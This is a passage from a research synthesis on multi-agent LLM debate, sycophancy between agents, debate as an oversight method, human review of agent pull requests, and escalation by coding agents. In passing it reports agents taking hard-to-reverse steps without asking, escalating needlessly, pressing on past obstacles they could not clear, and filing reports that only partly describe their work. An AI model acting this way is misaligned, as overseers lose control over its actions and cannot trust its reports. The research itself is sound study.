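In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this with five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' responses.

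| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | After two rounds of debate | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

On average, the agents would have done better to vote immediately, without debating. Debate did slightly better on some question sets, such as medical questions for Qwen.

Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from how researchers marked the answers. With the 2023 study's method of finding the final answer in a model's response, debate beat voting on school maths problems by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, which made marking more reliable, voting won by 94% to 89%.

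### Why debate alone may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a number for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to an answer's number for every agent that gave it. Its new chance of being right is

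new p = (a + c) / (A + n)

where a is its old number for the right answer, A is the total of its old numbers, and c is how many of the n answers it read were right.

Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time.

| Right answers among the three | Chance of this | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
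| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is exactly 60%. If the agents are equally likely to be right, the average equals p whatever the numbers, because the expected value of c is n × p and a is A × p. The expected new value is therefore (Ap + np) / (A + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one.

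Agents still change their minds in individual debates, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes away from it, but the changes cancel out on average. The majority vote can become slightly less accurate, because agents that have all read the same answers no longer make independent mistakes. In the example, the three agents' majority vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after.

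The proof requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail otherwise, for example if two of three agents can't see each other's answers. The proof also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. An agent that handled an objection this way would give a failing test the same weight as an unsupported "this is wrong".

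Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round. Their figures for Qwen fit this on four of the seven question sets, where accuracy changed by about one point or less between the first and fifth rounds. On the other three, which covered arithmetic, school maths and formal logic, debate lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points.

### When a good argument counts for more than a vote

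Debate helps when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. The theorem covers the case where they are equally persuasive. If the agents in the example instead add 2 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, because right answers tend to come with better arguments, the expected chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%. If wrong answers get the double weight, it falls to 53%.

Several later papers look for ways to give right answers this advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy should rise if agents give more weight to confident peers, as long as confident agents are more likely to be right. Starting with more varied answers also helps, but only because the group is then more likely to have the right answer at the outset. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training can have a similar effect if it makes an agent's private assessment of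 the debate tend towards the right answer.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi's theorem with another theory, in which one response that points strongly to the right answer makes the next round more accurate than it would otherwise be. This effect depends on whether the other agents can recognise the good response.

The theorem may not apply to open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no fixed list of answers for agents to count, so debate could improve the quality of the work. A disputed patch is partly open-ended too, because the author agent and the critic may begin with two options, keeping the patch or adding a lock, and then find a third, such as a lock that a process can take twice.

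Choi and colleagues tested locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right, so that later rounds could only correct mistakes. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The method requires already knowing the right answers, so they also tried using the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both versions beat ordinary debate on average but fell short of a simple vote on the first answers.

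### Weaker peers and abandoned right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups that mixed stronger and weaker models. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had each group debate for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three sets, and repeated this five times.

Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. All ten groups got worse on common-sense questions. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Six groups improved on school maths, although Choi and colleagues found that debate did worse than voting on questions from the same set.

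Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This can happen in a strong group even if debate is fairly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because the group starts with many more right answers. More worryingly, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. An agent defending its work against two critics is in this position. Being outnumbered is some evidence that it is wrong, but much weaker evidence if the critics are copies of one model.

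Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This incentive didn't significantly reduce how often the agents abandoned right answers, and in many cases they abandoned them more often.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job in the debate, which for a debater is to hold an accurate position when others disagree. This definition depends on why an agent agrees, which is hard to observe because an agent that has changed its mind for a good reason may write much the same reply as one that wants to avoid an argument.

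To measure sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 100, how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. On common-sense questions, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during disagreements. But the researchers had told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so part of the correlation comes from how they measured sycophancy. The correlation doesn't prove that agents changed their answers out of a wish for harmony.

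They also counted "disagreement collapse", in which agents disagree, at least one is right, and the debate doesn't end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. This is much broader than the collapse of a correct majority, since it includes debates in which an agent with the right answer never gives way. On common-sense questions, the rate was 86% for two copies of Llama 3.3-70B and 49% for three.

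The researchers then instructed each agent to adopt a personality on an eight-step scale. The scale ran from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks agreement even if that means being less accurate. With two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the common-sense questions ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations of personalities, and was lowest with two peacemakers. With Qwen and Llama paired, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and was highest with two troublemakers.

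Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two personalities, but their results are stronger evidence against pairing two peacemakers than for any particular mixture. A single Qwen agent, with no debate and no assigned personality, got 85.5% of the same questions right. Giving personality instructions to an author agent and its critic is therefore unlikely to help much.

On a set of harder exam questions, three copies of Qwen were right 72.1% of the time after debating, compared with 66.5% for a single copy. Yao and colleagues didn't report how accurate a vote on the three copies' first answers would have been, so the improvement may have come from having three votes rather than from the debate.

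### Three routes to failure

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of having another try. They tested teams of ten copies of a small model under three conditions, each ending in a vote. In the first, the agents debated. In the second, each agent revised its own answer alone. In the third, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone would change their answers.

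| Questions and model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Hard maths, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Hard maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

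Revising alone beat debate in every comparison, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text, mostly because each agent had to read the others' reasoning.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate failed. One is conformity, where agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round. Qwen agents did this 85.5% of the time on the exam questions. On maths, the rate was 69.4% with two peers and 73.4% with nine, so two peers were almost enough to produce the full effect. These rates include agents that adopted a common answer because it was right, so they don't measure harm directly.

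Another is what they call contextual fragility, where reading other agents' reasoning disrupts an agent's own. Ministral agents lost 70% of their right answers to the maths problems after reading their peers' reasoning, while Qwen agents lost only 6.9%. The extra material seems to have confused the Ministral agents. They weren't conforming, because the team agreed less after debating than after revising alone. If fragile models also review code, an author agent would do better to send its critic the few relevant lines than the whole history of the dispute.

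In the remaining failure, some agents have the right answer but the vote goes against them. At least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of the maths problems, while the team was right on 20.7%. The same comparison is less informative for the exam questions, which had four options, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random would be right 94% of the time.

### Collapses and corrections in 6,925 debates

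Final accuracy can hide many changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) therefore recorded whether the majority was right before and after each debate. Three copies of one model answered an exam question and then debated it for three rounds. The table shows their results for GLM-4.6 on 200 questions.

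| | Last majority right | Last majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First majority right** | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| **First majority wrong** | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| **Total** | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5% after debate. Of 152 correct majorities, 6 (3.9%) became wrong, and of 48 wrong ones, 5 (10.4%) became correct. Debate was more than twice as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one, but accuracy still fell because the group started with three times as many correct majorities as wrong ones. At these rates, debate would raise accuracy only for a group whose first majority was right less than about 73% of the time. Like criticism from a single AI reviewer, debate helps less as the original work gets better.

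Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses in the study's main set of 6,925 debates. About 59% of them began in the first round, 19% in the second and 23% in the third. One way to protect correct answers is to freeze every group's first answer, which is what an author agent does if it ignores all objections. The researchers calculated what effect this would have had in the 6,525 debates between models that they ran on their own computers.

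| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Corrections lost per collapse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All four | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

Freezing would have prevented 251 collapses and lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Freezing would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. With Llama, the threshold would be 1.14 times. For a payments program, where a missed fault is probably the worse error, ignoring all argument looks like a bad policy with any of these models.

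In a separate set of 1,255 debates, however, freezing would have helped more often than it hurt. It would have prevented 129 collapses and lost 97 corrections, though the gain of 2.6 points could be due to chance. Restoring the first answer only when the majority changed in the first round would have prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All the collapses in this set came from four of its seven sources. On the other three, this second rule would have lost 7 corrections without preventing any collapses.

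Li and colleagues tried to predict which debates should be frozen. They measured how readily each model changed its answers under pressure, and tuned a program to freeze the riskiest debates. When they tuned it to improve overall accuracy, it froze none. Early disagreement was no better as a trigger for freezing, because it came before both corrections and collapses.

Model families differed widely in the share of correct first majorities they lost: zero for the one DeepSeek model, 0.3% for Google's models, 1.5% for OpenAI's, 2.2% for Anthropic's, 8.5% for Meta's, 10.2% for Phi and 25.1% for Qwen. The family name is still a poor guide, because individual Qwen models ranged from 5.1% to 47.6%, and different models answered different selections of questions. A model that often revises its answers isn't necessarily worse, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost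 the same rate, yet Llama lost about four times the share of correct majorities that Claude did.

These counts are partly luck. When three agents gave three different answers, Li and colleagues recorded the one that came first alphabetically as the majority. This accounted for about 10% of the recorded majorities in the part of the data they checked. A group can therefore appear to collapse or recover when it has only settled on one of several answers.

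### Revising with peers or alone

The same study compared debate with private revision, and its results seem to contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna. Li and colleagues saved each group's first answers, then had the agents continue from them, either reading one another's responses or seeing only their own previous one. In all 11 experiments with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, debate produced more right answers than private revision. The difference was statistically clear in seven.

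Ties explain part of this, because the researchers counted a group as wrong in these experiments if it ended without a majority. Agents that revise alone have no reason to converge, so they tend to stay split. Suppose three agents give three different answers, one of them right. If they debate and all settle on one of the answers at random, they are right a third of the time, but if they stay split, they are always counted as wrong, even though they know just as much.

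In 12 further experiments, mostly with ordinary models, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than private revision when ties counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave ties partial credit, equal to the chance that a random choice would be right, the results ranged from a 1.6-point advantage for debate to a 0.4-point advantage for private revision. Debate still had a small but statistically clear advantage in seven of the 12 experiments.

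They didn't report partial credit for the reasoning models. The largest gap among them was 50 right answers out of 1,324 hard maths problems, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. Their figures imply that 108 of these groups began without a majority and that debate brought 58 of them to the right answer, which accounts for most of the improvement from debate. A random choice between differing answers would be right at most half the time, so the agents probably did a little better than choosing at random, though some might have found the answer on a second try without debate.

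In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate had no such advantage. Its teams had ten members, and its voting rule broke ties by adding up the agents' stated confidence. The agents read only shortened versions of their peers' reasoning, about 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) each, which may have left out the step that showed who was right. The study's models were small, and one of them was easily confused. The number of peers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen did no better with debate than with self-correction even when each agent read only two peers' reasoning. Neither study changed all these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

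Thinking for longer may be a better use of time than debate. In experiments by Li and colleagues, debate raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy at low effort from 69.2% to 73.3%. At medium effort, its first vote was already right on 74.6% of the questions, and debate raised that to 77.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that one agent allowed to write ten times as much as usual could match or beat a debating team with much less computation. An author agent that is unsure about an objection might therefore gain more from studying the code for longer than from asking for another round of argument.

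### When one agent holds the decisive fact

In all these debates, the agents were given the same question and differed only in how they answered it. But disputes between working agents often arise because one knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985.

Suppose four people must choose between two suppliers. All four know the same three points in favour of supplier B, and each also knows one point in favour of supplier A that the others don't. If all the points matter equally, each person alone would favour B, but if they pooled what they know, they would favour A by four points to three.

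Human groups often fail to pool what they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two reasons. Facts that everyone knows come up more often in discussion, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), groups were much less likely to find the right option when its advantages were spread among members than when everyone had all the facts.

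AI agents make the same mistake. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents running GPT-4.1 were highly accurate when given all the information. When it was split among them, they converged mainly on the facts they shared and had difficulty bringing out facts that only one of them had.

Anthropic's test on groups of four agents was also a hidden-profile task, with 400 discussions for each model. The agents discussed cases such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted between two options. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents should have settled the choice in favor of the right one. As noted earlier, Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time and the other models 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option a majority 31% of the time,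 so the other models did little or no better than chance after a full discussion.

In the hidden-profile test, an agent with a decisive fact has to realise that the others lack it and keep pressing the point after the group seems to agree. The others have to let that agent's evidence outweigh their shared view. Anthropic compares this with its test in which one of four scouts lied and the listener had to doubt a single source. Making agents more trusting or more sceptical in general would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other.

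The agent that wrote the balance patch is in much the same position as the member with the decisive fact. If three critics who haven't seen the calling function ask for a lock, a vote would go three to one against the patch, so the agent should share the function before anyone votes. The critics could help by asking what the agent has seen that they haven't.

### Work that agents can test

Li and colleagues say they didn't test tool use, retrieval or longer work in which agents gather evidence, all of which make up a large part of a coding agent's job. In a closed quiz, agents can only weigh one another's reasoning, and right answers may be no more persuasive than wrong ones. But if a critic can produce a failing test, its objection should count for far more than a vote. A test that reliably exposes a fault can have some of the same effect as when Choi and colleagues kept right answers from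 being changed, since a sensible agent won't go back to a version it has seen fail.

Tests don't remove the problem entirely. A race condition can go undetected through a thousand test runs, and agents may disagree about whether a test represents how customers will use the program. Agents also have to act on the result, and the infrastructure agent in the study by Mao and colleagues found evidence that its work was sound but damaged it anyway. The quiz results are more relevant to disputes that no test can settle, such as those about design.

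Quiz debates also differ from code review in form. Most quiz debates have at least three equal agents who answer at the same time and then vote. A code review usually has one author, who has already worked on the problem, and one critic, who speaks up only after finding something to object to. With only two agents, a majority vote can't correct a mistake, and neither agent can be outnumbered. The rates of collapse and correction in quizzes therefore shouldn't be used to predict how often an author agent will wrongly give in.

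The quiz studies show that agreement is weak evidence of being right. Agents can agree because they have read the same answers, because they lack the same fact, or because one of them stopped arguing. A maintainer who reads that the author agent and its critic now agree should check what changed between the objection and the agreement. A new test result or a newly shared file is a good reason for the critic to withdraw the objection or for the author agent to change its patch, but hearing the same claim a third time is not.

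Anthropic's search for security holes comes closer to real work, because its 45 agents reviewed findings they could check against actual programs. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 holes, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the parts of the programs that both the group and the separate agents searched, they found about the same number of holes per unit of computation. Anthropic didn't report how often a reviewer and a finder disagreed, or which of them the arbiter sided with.

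A direct experiment would give pairs of agents code patches whose faults researchers already know, with valid objections to some and mistaken objections to others. Half the pairs could only talk, and the other half could also run the code. Comparing how often each half abandoned correct patches and fixed faulty ones would show how much of the trouble in quiz debates comes from agents having no way to check their answers.

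## What human review of a dispute adds and costs

In the earlier cost example, escalating was barely worthwhile even if the maintainer was wrong only 10% of the time. The evidence below comes from experiments in which people and models judged other kinds of argument, and from records of how people review agents' code. None of the experiments gave a maintainer a real dispute between working agents.

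### Debate as an aid to a weaker judge

Someone who can't work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two experts has the better case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a method for supervising AI on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. It differs from multi-agent debate, where the agents vote and there is no judge. When agents disagree about a patch and the maintainer decides, the process is roughly the one Irving and his colleagues described, with the maintainer as judge.

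Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate that resembles code review. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only the proposer.

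They tried five pairs of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 14 to 16 points, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. One of these gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and its presence seemed to make the judge check less. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

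The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. Its contribution fell from 14 points to about 3 when Elasky and colleagues replaced one judge with a model as strong as the debaters. A maintainer who knows the locking code well may likewise gain little from the agents' arguments.

The critics' own mistakes were mostly failures to object. The table converts the reported shares of all cases into error rates.

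| Proposer and critic | Task | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Correct answers it opposed | Objections that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Code | 53% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% | 67% |

Objections from most of these critics were worth taking seriously, but their approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. In code, the mistaken objections usually came from tracing a program incorrectly. One critic overlooked a line that reduces a counter and concluded that a correct program gave the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the line, but the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who only reads the exchange could easily believe the critic, whereas running the program would show who was right.

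Judges can also invent faults. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge overruled them because it thought one line would corrupt a list, but the line above it prevented that.

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening position. A maintainer may therefore need only one statement from each side. But everyone in this experiment saw the whole problem, so it didn't test rebuttals that supply a missing file, like the one in which the author agent sent the critic the calling function.

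Some disputes can't be settled until a human decides what the right answer is. Elasky and colleagues used debates to audit 1,140 programming tasks, and changed the description or the tests of 768. One task was to produce a series of dates from 1 to 10 January, inclusive. Both debaters produced ten dates, but the test required nine. More argument about the code wouldn't have helped, because the person who set the task had to decide which number was right.

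### How well people judge arguments

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, saw arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about their topic.

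A debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy may be no better than a coin toss. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%.

People were more accurate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. A maintainer judging a familiar program may do much better than a member of the public judging unfamiliar science, but neither study supports assuming an error rate of 10%.

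For a serious dispute, a company could ask several maintainers to review it. Carro and colleagues got their best accuracy, 65.3%, by combining people's separate answers and giving confident people more weight. Discussion didn't help. Groups that talked after reading the debate were 63.0% accurate before talking and 62.2% after. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, so a maintainer who feels unsure should say so.

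The AI judges were often more accurate than the people, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results support the earlier suggestion to let a third agent settle a narrow question of fact, at least when the only person available has no relevant knowledge.

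When an author agent escalates a dispute, the critic should state its own case. If the author agent alone summarises the dispute, the maintainer has a single adviser, and single advisers have misled human judges in experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. These advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, while an author agent argues for what it believes. But an author agent with a mistaken belief can mislead the maintainer just as effectively.

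### Hurried approvals and long waits

Accuracy in an experiment is also weak evidence of how accurate a reviewer will be with forty other changes waiting. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. People also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Yet the median time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

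Yu and colleagues think the reviewers got used to approving agents' work and examined it less, while changes waited longer in a queue. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

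In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers, 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of humans'. Almost all of the gap arose because reviewers approved a smaller share of agents' requests. Once approved, about 95% of requests were merged, whether an agent or a human wrote them. In one case, a team of AI reviewers commented two minutes after the coding agent Devin opened a pull request, but no one approved it, and Devin closed it eight days later because of inactivity.

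An agent that escalates may therefore not get the judgement it asked for, because the reviewer might approve quickly without reading the dispute or might not answer at all.

Review of agents' pull requests has become more common, but much of it doesn't involve people. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. In projects that received both kinds of pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents alone had reviewed 57.63% of the reviewed agent-written changes, and humans alone 8.08%. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more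 rounds with AI-written code.

If author agents escalated every objection, a maintainer could spend hours a day settling disputes. Suppose agents submit 50 patches a day and each dispute takes 20 minutes to settle. The critic from the earlier example, which has a 20% false alarm rate, objects to 26% of patches, so the maintainer would face 13 disputes a day and spend more than four hours on them.

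Suppose the author agents search for unlocked callers first. They change the patch if they find one, and escalate only if they find none and the critic still objects after seeing the result. With the same invented error rates as before, only about 1.3 disputes a day would reach the maintainer, taking less than half an hour. But about once every three days, the search would miss a real fault, the critic would withdraw its objection, and the faulty patch would go through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the patches do, and for payments it may not be.

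### Asking too little and asking too much

Agents also have to recognise when to ask. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts about agents. In 4.2% of them, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking (under-escalation), and in 1.2% it asked when it should have gone ahead (over-escalation).

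These shares of complaints don't show how often agents make either mistake. Complaints probably understate under-escalation, because people notice an unnecessary question immediately but may never learn about a step the agent should have asked them to approve. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the severity of over-escalation at only 1.93 out of 5 on average. These users considered under-escalation more serious and relatively hard to notice.

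Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both mistakes directly. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or confused three to five necessary facts in each. Agents could question a simulated human, which answered only if the question concerned one of these gaps. Recall is the share of gaps that an agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. The benchmark combines them:

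Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores only 14.5%.

| Model | Database tasks: recall | Database tasks: precision | Programming tasks: recall | Programming tasks: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
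| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On programming tasks, every model left more than 60% of the gaps unresolved, and nearly half or more of its questions were irrelevant. Opus solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for some. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model by rewarding it for asking good questions, and the gains carried over to the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

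In a dispute, the critic has already told the agent that something may be wrong, so the agent doesn't have to notice this by itself. But recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents bugs to fix in environments with deliberate obstacles, such as files they had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs. In about a third, they still carried on until they ran out of steps.

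Giving agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also caused a few unnecessary escalations, and one model hardly ever used it. The agents faced obstacles other than disputes, but the result suggests that designers who want author agents to escalate should give them an explicit way to do so. The agents nearly always named the obstacle in their reports, but 35.7% of the reports only partly described what they had done and checked.

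### A limit on revisions, followed by a report

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) builds escalation into a system for machining titanium rotor blades. Some agents calculate how to correct errors in a blade's shape. A critic agent then checks that the proposed correction answers the engineer's request and stays within safe limits, that every number comes from a calculation tool, and that retrieved evidence supports the stated constraints.

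The critic can accept the proposal, send it back with instructions, or escalate. It can review answers to the same request only a fixed number of times. If the proposal still fails a check after the last review, the critic must escalate it rather than accept it just to finish. An operator or engineer then receives a report containing the proposal, the checks it failed, and the minimum extra information the system needs. A human can overrule the critic, and the system records the override. Hoang and colleagues tested the system with measurements from 16 blades and simulated corrections, not in routine production.

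The last item lets the engineer supply a missing measurement instead of a ruling. For a dispute, the report should also include the author agent's answer to each failed check. It lists the critic's reasons for rejecting the proposal but no reply to them, which makes the critic the engineer's only adviser.

### An escalation note for the balance patch

A good note has to be short enough for a busy person to read. Teams at Anthropic coach their agents to ask questions in batches, repeat the key context, and limit how many items each person sees at once, according to the company's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026). This advice is based on experience rather than measurements.

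In this invented example, the critic has now read the calling function and agrees that it takes the lock. The critic still objects because a month-end job, in a repository that neither agent can open, also changes balances. The author agent might write the maintainer this note.

> Does the month-end job call `update_balance` directly? If you can't find out, should I merge my faster version anyway, or hold it? The critic wrote this summary: "Every caller in this repository takes the account's lock first, so those calls are safe, but the month-end job may not. If it calls `update_balance` while a payment is arriving, the payment could disappear without an error message. I would hold the patch until someone has checked." I would merge, because the developer guide requires every program to change balances through `apply_payment`, which takes the lock, and I think the job probably follows the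 guide. I can't rule out a direct call. The critic has read my view, and we agree on the evidence. A search found no unlocked caller in this repository. The balance was always right in 1,000 test runs with two payments at once, but those tests did not include the month-end job. Adding the lock that the critic first asked for makes the program hang. I have attached the search, both tests and our full exchange. Until you answer, I will leave the patch unmerged and work on the reporting task. Meanwhile, each update will take 40 milliseconds instead of 15, but no payments are at risk, because the current version changes each balance in a single database step. If the job calls the function directly, I will change the patch; otherwise, the critic will withdraw its objection.

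The critic wrote its own paragraph and read the author agent's, so the maintainer doesn't depend on one agent's version of the dispute. The note also separates a fact that someone can look up from a risk that only the maintainer can accept.

The note says plainly that silence doesn't count as approval, which matters when a review can take half a day or never arrive. If waiting is dangerous, for example because the current version is already losing payments, the author agent should say so in the first line and contact whoever handles urgent faults.

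The opening question also makes it harder to approve the patch without reading the note. If the maintainer replies only "looks good", the author agent doesn't know whether the month-end job is safe or the maintainer has accepted the risk. It should ask which before merging anything.
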